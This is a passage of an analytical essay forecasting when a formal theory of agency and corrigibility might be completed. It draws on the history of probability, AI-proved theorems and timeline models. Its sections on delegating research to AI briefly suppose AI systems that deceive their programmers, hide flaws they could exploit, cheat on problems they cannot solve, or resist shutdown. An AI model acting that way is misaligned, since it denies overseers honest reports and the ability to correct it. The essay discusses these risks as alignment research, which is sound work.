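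The measure also takes the agent's goal as given, and behaviour alone may not reveal the goal. Someone who loses every game of chess may be a bad player who wants to win or an excellent player who wants to lose. Any behaviour is perfect for an agent whose only goal is to behave that way. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann concluded from arguments like these that we essentially can't infer goals from behaviour alone. Kosoy disagrees, but considers the problem open. If we require theorems that apply to real systems, we need at least part of a descriptive theory, so formalizing agency will take longer.

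Existing AI systems could shorten the timeline for formalizing agency. Researchers can copy these systems exactly, rerun them from the same starting point and inspect every number inside them, which nobody could do with an agent before computers. Philosophers had to imagine a game against one's own duplicate. A programmer can now run one in an afternoon, though the result would show only what the system does, not what it should do.

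In a comment on *Agent foundations*, Cole Wyeth gives an example of what theorists can learn from these systems. Wyeth expected language models to predict data generated by AIXI's weighted programs reasonably well without extra training, and reports that they do. In a separate experiment, Peter Bloem found that training a model on similar data beforehand made it better at predicting text. Wyeth calls the connection "very loose", but still used an idealized theory to predict something about existing AI.

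### Neither quite mathematics nor quite science

Altair, who wrote the essay, doesn't expect to need experiments like these. He wants to understand something real, whereas mathematicians can study axioms that describe nothing real. But he works by reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems, rather than by testing theories against observations as scientists do. He thinks this is possible because agency doesn't depend on what an agent is made of.

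He also thinks we already have the information we need. Everyday experience was not enough to work out chemistry, because many different laws of matter would have fitted it. With AI, we know the underlying rules, which are the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, but we don't understand their consequences. The very powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, and he thinks creating one as an experiment would be too dangerous.

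His model is the theory of computation. He thinks Archimedes could not have discovered it, because nothing in Archimedes' life pointed him towards the idea of a computing machine. But people in Charles Babbage's time, the nineteenth century, could have worked it out without inventing the transistor, if they had needed to. Similarly, researchers developed much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had built a quantum computer.

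Altair described Turing as trying to understand computation to build better computers, but one commenter noted that Turing's 1936 paper answered a question in pure mathematics, Hilbert's decision problem. That matters for a forecast because computability was formalized only eight years after a precise question was posed, and nobody has asked an equally precise question about agency as a whole. Another commenter suspected that computation was unusually easy to formalize. A third suggested that agents may be more like the complex systems that scientists have to simulate because they can't predict them by proof.

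Altair's defenders can point to other successes that began with thought, including relativity and information theory. But according to the long critique of his essay, scientists trusted such ideas only after testing them, and we rarely hear about elegant mathematics that turned out to be useless. Altair answered that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and that he will look for applications once he has a theory. After more than three years he didn't have a theory, and he wouldn't be surprised to need a few more years.

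The history of probability partly supports each side. Bernoulli and Kolmogorov needed no experiments for their main results. But people trusted the classical definition because it worked for dice, annuities and measurements, and they noticed its limits when it failed. Altair may well be right that experiments won't supply the definition of an agent, but he has less to say about how we would know whether a proposed definition was right.

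### Does theory have to come first?

Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that people have often used things before they had a theory of them, but claim that people need certain insights beforehand when mistakes can kill people. They think developers might use methods nobody understands well to build a system more intelligent than any human, and that such a system would be unlikely to share human interests. Without a theory, developers would have to judge the system by intuition.

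Insurers used probability before it was formalized, and their mistakes were expensive but survivable. From 1808 the British government sold life annuities at prices based on a mortality table that underestimated how long people lived. The government lost money for about two decades, until the actuary John Finlaison collected better figures and it changed its prices.

Steam power was more dangerous. Engineers had used steam engines for over a century before Sadi Carnot published a general theory of them in 1824. High-pressure engines then transformed industry and transport, but their boilers often exploded. Engineers learned about heat and the strength of materials faster than they learned why boilers burst. In *High-pressure steam engines and computer software*, Leveson (1994) compared these engines to computers. She thought computers had caused few accidents by then because people had been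 cautious about letting them control dangerous devices, but warned that this use was growing quickly.

Both histories count against a general rule that theory must come first. But people could learn from a burst boiler because it destroyed one ship or factory and left others to study the wreck. If a powerful AI system caused a disaster that nobody could reverse, there would be no second attempt. The disagreement therefore depends on whether smaller failures will give enough warning before serious ones. Altair points out that nuclear physicists got their first reactions and detonations mostly right. They had a good theory, but they had also taken many measurements on smaller assemblies that could not sustain a chain reaction. This suggests that theory and safe experiments work best together, which is a weaker claim than Soares and Fallenstein's.

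Kosoy's case for theory doesn't depend on the theory being finished. We can't learn from data alone whether a result will hold for a larger system or a new design, but we sometimes can from data and theory together. In cryptography, a proof of security lets people concentrate on checking its assumptions, although it doesn't protect someone who chooses an easily guessed password, such as their birthday. Even without any calculation, an engineer who knows the concepts of heat, work, temperature and entropy can reason about engines much better than one who doesn't.

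If the same is true of agency, developers could benefit from better concepts decades before anyone completes the theory. Using those concepts could also speed up work on the theory, as the use of steam engines sped up the study of heat. But neither effect ensures that the theory will be ready when developers need it. Kosoy is fairly optimistic that her programme will lead to a solution, but finds it much harder to say whether one will arrive in time. Another researcher in the field judges, in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, that one more person would do more good by helping to slow down AI than by joining the work.

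## Could AI systems speed up the work?

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so the slow pace of past formalizations may be a poor guide to the pace of future ones. How much AI systems could speed up a theory of agency depends on which parts of the work they can do. The work includes proposing definitions, proving what follows from them, and judging whether the definitions capture the concept people had in mind.

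The interrupted match involved all three jobs. Pascal's method requires a player's share to be the average of what it would be after winning the next game and after losing it. Once someone has proposed this requirement, a computer can work out every share and test other rules against it. Tartaglia's rule meets the requirement at 1–0, where the leader's 42⅔ pistoles are the average of 53⅓ and 32, and at 2–0, where 53⅓ is the average of 64 and 42⅔. It fails only at 2–1, where the average is 48 and the rule gives 42⅔. Faster arithmetic would not have shown Tartaglia his mistake, because he didn't have the requirement. People also had to judge whether the new methods matched what they meant by a fair division, which Roberval questioned when he complained about imaginary games.

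The last bottleneck in formalizing probability was judging whether a set of axioms was sufficient. By 1933 several people had published rival foundations, and the decisive step in Kolmogorov's book was to declare one set of axioms sufficient. A machine that proved theorems from given axioms could not have done that for him. There was also an earlier bottleneck, since before 1915 mathematicians had no abstract theory of measure to judge.

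Proofs can help people judge, however. Broggi's claim about countable additivity went uncorrected for 16 years, and Ville's objection to collectives took 18 years to appear. The correction and the objection are both theorems about definitions already in print, so a system that quickly found such counterexamples could have avoided much of the delay. But a counterexample doesn't always settle the matter, since von Mises kept his theory despite Ville's objection.

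### What AI proved in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The proof shows that a fluid starting at rest can reach infinite speed in a finite time under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it by computer took another 17 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

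The agents had an exact target. The official problem text contains four statements, labelled A to D, and proving any one of them counts as a solution. OpenAI proved C and D. The agents also had a method to start from, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed, according to Scientific American. This is strong evidence that AI can prove very hard theorems from given definitions, but the agents did not have to decide what "break down" should mean.

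Some questions in agent foundations are already this precise. For example, nobody knows whether every reversible circuit with an astonishing coincidence has a short explanation, or whether an efficient algorithm can match Appel and Kosoy's bounds on learning. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues found no utility function that met all their requirements for a shutdown button. An AI system might find one, or prove that none exists, in which case researchers would have to give up a requirement. But nobody has stated exactly what would count as a general solution to the five-and-ten problem.

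### Yang–Mills theory

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that comes closer to formalizing a concept. It concerns quantum Yang–Mills theory, which grew out of equations that Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote in 1954. Theories of this type describe every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists have used them successfully for decades with approximations and simulations, so they had a working calculus. But nobody had proved that an exact mathematical theory was behind the calculations.

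Mathematicians already had axioms for such a theory. Arthur Wightman formulated one set in the 1950s, and Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader published another in 1973. The 1973 axioms are about averages, such as the average product of a field's values at several points. *Constructive QFT and formal mathematics* (2024), a set of lecture notes, lists the main conditions. One is that the averages stay the same if we move or rotate all the points together. Another is that when two groups of points are very far apart, the average of the whole product approaches the product of the two groups' averages, much as in Bohlmann's definition of independence. Mathematicians had found examples with one or two dimensions of space, but no realistic one with three.

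*Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, by Jaffe and Witten, is the official description of the prize problem. A solution must construct a Yang–Mills theory that satisfies axioms at least as strong as Wightman's or Osterwalder and Schrader's. It must also prove that the theory has a mass gap, a minimum energy needed to excite the field above its lowest state. OpenAI proved that the theory exists but not that it has a mass gap.

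The proof divides space and time into small cells, describes the field on the resulting lattice, and then lets the cells shrink. The hard part is controlling the quantities as the cells shrink. Tadeusz Bałaban had made the most progress on this by about 1989, and Chevyrev (2022) credits him with proving a form of stability on the lattice in three and four dimensions. According to a Russian news report, *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик* (Antipov, 2026), OpenAI's system wrote its first proof in September and finished the formal check in October.

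The speed is striking compared with earlier work on the free field, a much simpler theory in which particles do not affect each other. In February 2026, Douglas announced in *Formalization of quantum field theory* a Lean proof that the free field satisfies Osterwalder and Schrader's axioms in four dimensions. The project used AI coding assistants and took just over one person-year, which Douglas estimated was about ten times faster than such work used to be. The proof still assumed three theorems without proving them.

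OpenAI gave its Yang–Mills proof to a committee of five experts, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) described their main task as checking that the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones. In a later statement, they wrote that a computer can determine whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The theorem OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak to establish that its theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the construction passed.

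Satisfying the axioms can be too weak a test. *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) describes the computer-checked proof that the free field satisfies a version of them. We would therefore learn nothing about Yang–Mills theory from a theorem that some four-dimensional theory satisfies those axioms, even if a computer had checked the proof.

The committee accepted the existence proof less than three weeks after the announcement, although its members did not yet fully understand it and had used OpenAI's own model, Astra, to help them study the code. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on a physics blog, describes an earlier worry that the real difficulty would be social, because one expert might be convinced by a solution that another found totally unsatisfactory. The blogger now thinks this worry was probably wrong.

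The quick verdict is encouraging, but the committee could compare the theorem with definitions that specialists had been refining for decades. One of its members, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official problem statement. Nobody can yet judge a proposed definition of agency this way. The Yang–Mills proof is therefore mostly further evidence that AI can prove theorems. Long proofs often need new concepts, so this one may contain useful ones, but people still have to find and understand them. Ville's martingales, for example, began as a tool for one argument about random sequences, and Doob later made them a standard part of probability.

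### Who checks the definitions?

Even putting a familiar statement into code can go wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, gives a plausible but false version of Fermat's last theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake because they couldn't prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous because people can still prove it.

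Readers also have to check that the code states the right theorem. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena counts about 290 results with code, and in about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

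Definitions can be too long for anyone to check easily. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the theorem could be proved, because a mistake in the definition of a group would probably have made the list wrong and the proof impossible. Mathematicians can use this check because they already knew what the list should contain. For agency we have only a few checks of this kind, such as that an agent should take $10 over $5.

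All these definitions translated concepts that people already understood, but Soares and Fallenstein worried about handing over a task before anybody understands it. For example, someone who knows no probability theory might ask a machine for good ways to revise their confidence, and may not be able to tell whether it has found any.

Suppose someone asks a machine each morning for a number near 1 if it will rain and near 0 if it won't. It rains on 70 per cent of days, and nothing helps to predict which. One way to score the machine is by the average distance between its number and the truth, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Answering 0.7 every day gives an average error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while answering 1 every day gives only 0.3, so a machine that minimizes its average error will always answer 1. If the person squares the distances before averaging, answering 0.7 gives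 0.21 and answering 1 still gives 0.3, so the machine will answer 0.7. The first score rewards false certainty, even though both look sensible to a beginner.

This supports Soares and Fallenstein's argument but also suggests a limit to it. Delegating a badly understood task can work if mistakes are easy to see and correct. The person would soon notice that the machine reported certainty every day and was wrong on three days in ten. Gamblers and insurers could test the classical rules in much the same way before anyone had axioms. A mistake in a definition of corrigibility, however, might stay hidden until a powerful system resisted correction.

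Soares and Fallenstein also worry about the goals of the system doing the work. An automated engineer with poor vision could still help improve computer vision, since better vision would probably serve its own goals too. But if a highly intelligent system has a reason to deceive its programmers, they can't safely delegate any AI problem to it, including the problem of removing that reason. Soares and Fallenstein do allow that early systems could take over part of the work if people can trust the results enough.

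Computer-checked proofs make it much easier to trust an AI system's theorems. If the statement is right and a sound checker accepts the proof, it doesn't matter whether an honest system wrote it. No program can similarly check whether a definition captures a concept. Armstrong's correction for the shutdown button sounds safe but can reward gambling, a flaw that researchers found and published. An AI system that stood to gain from such a flaw might not report it.

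An AI system may also return a bad definition because it has no good one. AI systems sometimes cheat when given a problem they cannot yet solve, as 4 gravitons points out. Failure to prove a correctly stated theorem in Lean is usually obvious. But an AI system can always produce some definition of agency, and if Ngo's original doubts were right, there may be no good general definition to find.

### Can many agents replace many years?

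More workers can speed up a project if its parts can be done at the same time, but some work has to happen in order. Formalizing the classification of finite simple groups was work of the first kind. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff and dozens of AI agents turned it into about 43 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Mathematicians had already divided the proof into separate results, so an agent could work on one while assuming that others would prove the rest.

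Work on a definition is harder to divide, because changing the definition changes everything built on it. Some ideas also depend on earlier ones. Lebesgue built his integral on Borel's idea of measure, Radon built a theorem on that integral, Nikodym extended Radon's theorem, and Kolmogorov used Nikodym's theorem to define conditional probability. These steps took about 40 years, and twice as many mathematicians would probably not have completed them in half the time.

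Alignment research seems to have the same problem. New researchers with original ideas have tended to start new programmes instead of helping to finish existing ones. Kosoy's sets of probabilities, Wentworth's natural latents and Christiano's heuristic arguments, for example, mostly developed separately. This is reasonable when nobody knows which approach will work, but it doesn't get any one programme finished much sooner.

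Suppose each researcher follows a separate route to a theory of agency, and each route takes between 20 and 40 years, with every length equally likely. One researcher will take 30 years on average. With n researchers, the first to finish will take an average of

20 + 20/(n + 1) years,

which is 24 years for four researchers and 20.2 for 99. No number of researchers can bring it below 20. If they could divide a 30-year project perfectly, four of them would finish in seven and a half years.

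AI agents can partly escape this limit because they can take each step faster, as well as work in large numbers. In the Navier–Stokes project, 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, a total of 880,000 hours, or about 100 years of nonstop work. Any ideas that depended on earlier ones were still worked out within those 88 hours, so we shouldn't assume that a long series of mathematical insights has to take decades. But people had already found the starting method and the exact question before the agents began.

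AI systems could also prevent some of the kinds of delay that slowed probability. Kolmogorov seems not to have known about Bohlmann's axioms, and Jessen proved Daniell's theorem again ten years later. An AI system that can search the whole literature might have found both the axioms and the theorem. But it might also keep a poor record of its sources. Douglas, Gross and colleagues found that OpenAI's Yang–Mills submission did not properly credit the earlier work it rests on. Copies of one model may also miss the same ideas, so 10,000 of them may try far fewer than 10,000 approaches.

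People are still the slowest part of the process. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's new manuscripts as "raw research data", which outside experts have to turn into scientific understanding. Suppose a theory needs 20 years of mathematics and another 10 for people to test its definitions, find where they fail and agree on better ones. If AI does the mathematics a hundred times faster, the total falls from 30 years to 10.2, and another hundredfold speed-up would save only about ten weeks.

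The ten years could shrink too, because AI can look for counterexamples and work out what a definition implies in unfamiliar cases. The final judgement about whether a definition is right is harder to hand over. People who want a definition of corrigibility because they don't yet trust powerful AI systems can't rely on such a system to make that judgement.

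## What forecast does the history support?

The simplest way to turn a past duration into a forecast is to assume a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of success every year until somebody succeeds. If the average wait is T years, the chance of success within the next x years is

1 − e^(−x/T).

Probability took 279 years to get from the Pascal–Fermat letters to Kolmogorov's book. If that is the average wait, a theory of agency has a 3.5 per cent chance of arriving within ten years. Changing only the starting date raises that chance. If we count from Hilbert's lecture, the average wait is 33 years and the chance is 26 per cent. If we count from Borel's strong law, the wait is 24 years and the chance is 34 per cent. If we count from Nikodym's theorem, three years before the book, the chance is 96 per cent.

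Agreeing on a starting date would not help much, because a single duration is poor evidence about an average. With a constant hazard rate, about one wait in twenty lasts more than three times the average, and about one in twenty lasts less than a twentieth of it. So a wait of 33 years is compatible with an average of anything from 11 to 660 years. The chance that a wait ends within ten years is 60 per cent if the average is 11 years and 1.5 per cent if it is 660.

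### Using the time already spent

Another method ignores probability's history and uses only the time people have already spent on agency. Suppose they have spent t years, and today is equally likely to fall anywhere between the start of the work and its completion. They will finish within x years if the t years make up at least t/(t + x) of the whole period. The chance of this is 1 − t/(t + x), or

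x/(t + x).

If we count from MIRI's 2014 research agenda, t is 12 and the chance for the next ten years is 10/22, or 45 per cent. If we count from von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 axioms for utility, t is 82 and the chance is 10/92, or 11 per cent.

We can test this rule on the history of probability. In 1923, counting from 1654 would have given axioms a 3.6 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, and counting from Hilbert's lecture would have given them 30 per cent. Kolmogorov's book appeared exactly ten years later, so counting from the lecture gave the better forecast. But in 1910 the same count would have given 50 per cent, and the axioms did not arrive in the next ten years.

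The rule is a variant of Laplace's formula for the chance that the next ball drawn is white, with each year of work treated as a draw from the urn. The answer from Laplace's formula depends on the unit of time. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, shows that it gives a new project a 91 per cent chance of success in its first ten years if each draw is a year, but 83 per cent if each is two years and 99 per cent if each is a month. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, proposed a correction that removes this dependence. For a problem that nobody has solved, their correction gives x/(t + x).

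Both methods assume that somebody will eventually succeed. Suppose instead that in 2014 we had put the chance of never getting a theory of agency at 30 per cent, and the average wait, if a theory does come, at 33 years. Even if a theory is coming, there was a 70 per cent chance that we would still not have it after 12 years, so its absence raises the chance of never getting one only from 30 to 38 per cent. The chance of success in the next ten years is then 16 per cent, instead of the 26 per cent we get by assuming eventual success.

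### Semi-informative priors

Davidson's own method is more careful. He designed it to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. Its four inputs are the date when serious work began, what counts as a trial (such as a year of work), the chance that the first trial succeeds, and the number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. For example, if the first trial had a 1/100 chance of success and 50 trials have failed, the chance for the next trial is 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/105 with ten and 1/600 with a tenth of one. Davidson finds 1/150 the most reasonable.

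With one virtual success, a first-trial chance of 1/N and n failures so far, the chance of success within the next m trials is

m/(N − 1 + n + m).

N − 1 is the median wait we would have expected before any work began. Setting it to zero gives x/(t + x) again, so that simple rule leaves out any initial expectation that hard problems take a long time.

History can suggest a value for the median. Davidson lists 11 ambitious scientific and technological projects that succeeded, with a median of 75 years. The seven concepts that this report compared with probability earlier have a median of 74 years. Bergal's list of mathematical conjectures implies a first-trial chance of about 1/170. The next table shows the resulting chance of a theory of agency within ten years.

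| Median wait expected at the start | Counting from 2014 | Counting from 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years (the simple rule) | 45% | 11% |
| 33 years | 18% | 8% |
| 75 years | 10% | 6% |
| 169 years | 5% | 4% |
| 279 years | 3% | 3% |

If we expect a long wait, the starting date matters much less, because a few decades of failure are unsurprising. The expected wait matters most, and history does not determine it. Davidson prefers a chance of success on the first trial between 1/1000 and 1/100 for AGI, and thinks people could reasonably differ from his estimates by a factor of three or more. He also gives conjectures the least weight of his four reference classes (the sets of past cases he uses to estimate a new one), because proving a conjecture is unlike developing AGI. Proving a conjecture is also unlike finding a definition of agency.

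The method can also handle the objection that people have thought about agents since antiquity. In his AGI forecast, Davidson tried counting from 5000 BC, but gave less weight to years with less technological or economic progress, or fewer people. The seven thousand years before 1956 then count as 139 to 220 modern years. With a first-trial chance of 1/300, this lowers his estimated probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 per cent to about 3 per cent.

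One reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explanation of the method, objects in a comment that a "first trial" has no clear meaning, so nobody can sensibly give it a probability. Davidson answers that the trials are only a way of producing a distribution over the total wait. That seems right, since we can say "an even chance within 75 years" without mentioning trials.

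A more serious weakness is that the method ignores direct evidence of how close people are to the goal. In 2021 Davidson's central estimate for AGI by the end of 2036 was 8 per cent, which looks far too low after the progress of the past five years, though he intended it as a starting point to be adjusted with other evidence. For agency, the direct evidence mostly suggests that formalization is further off than the method implies, because people still have no agreed rules for how an embedded agent should choose.

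### More researchers and faster research

Years of work are a crude measure of effort if the number of researchers changes, so Davidson also defines a trial as a 1 per cent increase in the total researcher-years so far. This definition allows for diminishing returns, since each further 1 per cent takes more work than the last. It raises his central estimate for AGI from about 4 per cent to 8 per cent, because AI research had been growing faster than research in general.

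A commenter on MIRI's January 2024 strategy update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment. If 15 people have worked on agency since 2014, they have put in 180 researcher-years. Ten more years would raise the total to 330, through 61 successive increases of 1 per cent. With 60 people, the total would rise to 780, through 147 such increases. If each increase counts as one trial, four times as many researchers produce only 2.4 times as many trials. If the ten-year chance of success was 10 per cent with 15 people, it would be about 22 per cent with 60.

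AI could have a larger effect by making each researcher faster. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that on 1 August OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by an unreleased model, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. If AI made all the work on agency ten times faster, an average wait of 279 years would fall to about 28. The chance of success within ten years would rise from 3.5 to 30 per cent, about the same increase as we get by measuring the wait from 1900 instead of 1654.

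But if judging definitions is a third of the work and people still do it at their old pace, making the rest ten times faster makes the whole only 2.5 times faster. The 3.5 per cent then becomes 9 per cent. With an average wait of 33 years, the chance rises from 26 to 53 per cent, whereas it would rise to 95 per cent if all the work were ten times faster.

### What practitioners have expected

People who work on agency have seldom predicted when they will finish a theory. Wentworth (2021) came closest in *The Plan*. He gave his plan for alignment a better than even chance of working in time, although his median estimate for AGI was only 10 to 15 years away. The plan began with sorting out "our fundamental confusions about agency". He expected that within about five years the field would have a general roadmap and set of tools, or at least that he would have a workable paradigm of his own.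 He based this estimate on the rate of progress at the time and a gut feeling about how close the ideas were.

Nearly five years later, the field still has no shared roadmap. By the end of 2024 Wentworth had largely given up hope that it would get one soon, and put the chance of a good outcome below 50 per cent. He also thought that he and David Lorell had achieved far more than he would have expected in 2020. *The Plan − 2025 Update* calls their natural latents a "major foothold" but describes the search for the next one as wide open. One reader, who had not followed the recent work closely, replied that the theory tries to generalize from too few examples and that progress looked small compared with what the plan needed.

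Wentworth's aim also changed. In 2021 he wanted to build an AI that learns human values and optimizes for them. *The Plan − 2023 Version* proposes understanding an AI's internal concepts well enough to choose a good goal from among them. A theory could be good enough for one of these purposes but not the other, so his estimates do not all refer to the same result.

In an interview with Petillo after MIRI had turned to policy work, Kosoy said there were probably "still multiple decades" left before the arrival of AI that threatens human survival. She didn't estimate when her theory would be finished, and said only that a solution in five years would be better than one in ten, and one in ten better than one in twenty. Altair's "few more years" does refer to a theory, but he said only that this timeline wouldn't surprise him.

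MIRI's change of strategy is the best-known pessimistic judgement. In its January 2024 update, MIRI called it "very unlikely" that alignment research would move quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It would continue some research but expected to give policy and communications a higher priority. Yudkowsky and Soares went further and thought people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of ability, but should first find ways to make humans more intelligent.

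In June 2024, MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave to work independently. MIRI said this was because Soares and Yudkowsky doubted such work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". In December, MIRI (2024) in effect described progress as "far too slow" and said a catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research.

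MIRI's pessimism came from comparing the speed of alignment research with the speed of AI progress. A theory that takes 15 years is too late if dangerous AI arrives in ten, so the pessimism does not imply that the theory needs a century. MIRI's earlier admission that a research push had "largely failed" was about the engineering-heavy programme it began in 2017, not this theory.

The commenter who counted 10 to 20 researchers thought that they might solve alignment, or at least become much less confused, within ten years. Physicists looked for the ether for decades before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. Such progress can look sudden to outsiders, which is a good reason not to treat a confused field as hopeless. But Einstein, Newton and Darwin all succeeded, so we can't use their examples to estimate how often a confused field has such a breakthrough within ten years.

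### Will the theory come before very capable AI?

Estimates of the time until very capable AI vary widely, but many are shorter than any plausible average wait for a theory. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their estimates for AGI had a median of 9 years and a mean of 14.6, and one person estimated 52. The team behind *AI 2027* has since published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox write that in this scenario the United States and China agree to slow down, spend a cautious decade solving alignment, and reach superintelligence in 2040 "rather than in the next few years". Tremlett (2026) explains in *AI 2040* that the scenario is a positive vision rather than a straightforward prediction, so 2040 is a date the team hopes for.

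Suppose very capable AI and a theory of agency each have a constant hazard rate, with average waits of a and T years. If they are independent, the chance that the theory comes first is

a/(a + T).

The chance that the theory comes first is 13 per cent if a is 5 and T is 33, and 38 per cent if a is 20 instead. If T is 279, the chances are about 2 and 7 per cent. Working on the theory 2.5 times faster would reduce a T of 33 to about 13, which would raise the chance to 27 per cent if a is 5. But the two waits are not really independent, because AI that speeds up the theory would probably speed up AI research too.

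A delay until 2040 would give theorists 14 years. Their chance of finishing in that time is 35 per cent if the average wait for a complete theory is 33 years, and 5 per cent if it is 279 years. An international agreement to slow down would therefore help a great deal, but developers could not count on having a complete theory by the end of it.

### Forecasts for agency

To combine the main adjustments, suppose we expected a median wait of 75 years, put the chance of "never" at 30 per cent when the work began, and count each future year as 2.5 ordinary ones because of AI. Davidson's formula then gives a theory of agency a 15 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2036 if we date the start of the work to 2014, and 7 per cent if we date it to 1944. By the end of 2056, the chances are 31 and 17 per cent.

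These figures are for formalization as described at the start, which requires agreed definitions, theorems that apply to real systems, and users outside the founding group. Because researchers have not yet agreed even on definitions, the lower end of the range seems better for the next ten years. About 8 per cent by 2036 and 25 per cent by 2056 are reasonable estimates, though different assumptions could justify figures two or three times higher or lower.

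Parts of the theory could come much sooner. The next table gives rough chances of reaching each milestone by the end of 2036. These chances are judgements informed by the calculations above. An axiom system counts here if it covers the whole topic and supports general theorems, even if it has rivals.

| Topic | Working calculus | Axiom system | Agreed interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory for choices that others predict or copy | 15% | 30% | 3% |
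| Embedded agency, all four problems | 10% | 15% | 2% |
| Corrigibility, shutdown only | 40% | Reached, with rivals | 15% |
| Corrigibility in general | 10% | 20% | 3% |

Philosophers have debated Newcomb's problem for 57 years, so the simple rule puts the chance of agreed answers in decision theory within ten years at 10/67, or 15 per cent. The possibility that they will never agree lowers this estimate, and help from AI raises it, perhaps by as much. Axioms are more likely than agreement, because someone could state exactly what would follow if a decision function had a different output without having to persuade causal decision theorists to follow the resulting advice.

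Embedded agency has a lower chance because it needs progress on all four of its problems. If each problem had an independent 50 per cent chance of being solved, the chance of solving all four would be about 6 per cent. But the problems overlap, and one good idea might solve several, so 15 per cent seems a fairer estimate for axioms.

Shutdown is the most promising topic because it is narrow. Researchers have already written down requirements, trained small agents to meet some of them, and found flaws in proposed solutions. Accepting correction in general is much less clear, and theorists would first have to agree on what it includes.

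The low figures for an agreed interpretation are based on probability, which has gone 372 years without one. Under the simple rule, the chance that probability gets one in the next ten years is 10/382, or 2.6 per cent. The figure for shutdown is higher because people can more easily agree on whether a machine has switched off.

### Early signs

Agreement between groups that started separately would be one of the best early signs. Ulam's axioms of 1932, for example, were close to the ones Kolmogorov published the next year. A comparable sign for agency would be a proof that two independent research programmes define an agent in equivalent ways.

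Suppose such a proof has a 60 per cent chance of appearing by 2030 if the theory will be finished by 2036, and a 10 per cent chance otherwise. Seeing the proof by 2030 would raise the estimated chance of finishing the theory by 2036 from 8 to 34 per cent, and not seeing it would lower that chance to 4 per cent. But Ulam's announcement came only a year before Kolmogorov's book, so such a proof might appear only shortly before the theory is finished.

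Wentworth's latest update suggests more specific tests. In a box of gas, collisions soon destroy almost all useful information about individual molecules, so only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume help predict what the gas will do. Natural latents can help pick out quantities like these, but they don't supply the laws that connect them, such as the law that halving the volume at a fixed temperature doubles the pressure. A general method for finding such laws from the motion of the molecules would make a theory of shared concepts more likely, and physicists could check its results against laws they already know.

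Practical use would be stronger evidence than another theorem. Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to edit pictures by changing natural latents inside an image generator, and it did not work very well. If engineers outside the field began to rely on such a tool, the forecast for the whole theory should rise. For decision theory, the evidence would be that engineers need an agreed rule to solve a practical problem involving many copies of an AI agent. Mathematicians settled on axioms for probability only after they had a similar need.

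For corrigibility, the 40 per cent estimate for shutdown should rise if large AI systems trained by Thornley's method still don't interfere with the shutdown button in situations unlike their training. It should fall if they learn to resist shutdown in ways the theory did not predict.

The speed-up from AI may also be smaller than 2.5. If AI systems prove hundreds of theorems about agents by 2030 and researchers still use several incompatible definitions, we should count each future year as only one ordinary year. With 2014 as the starting year, this change alone lowers the calculated chance for the ten years to 2036 from 15 to 7 per cent.
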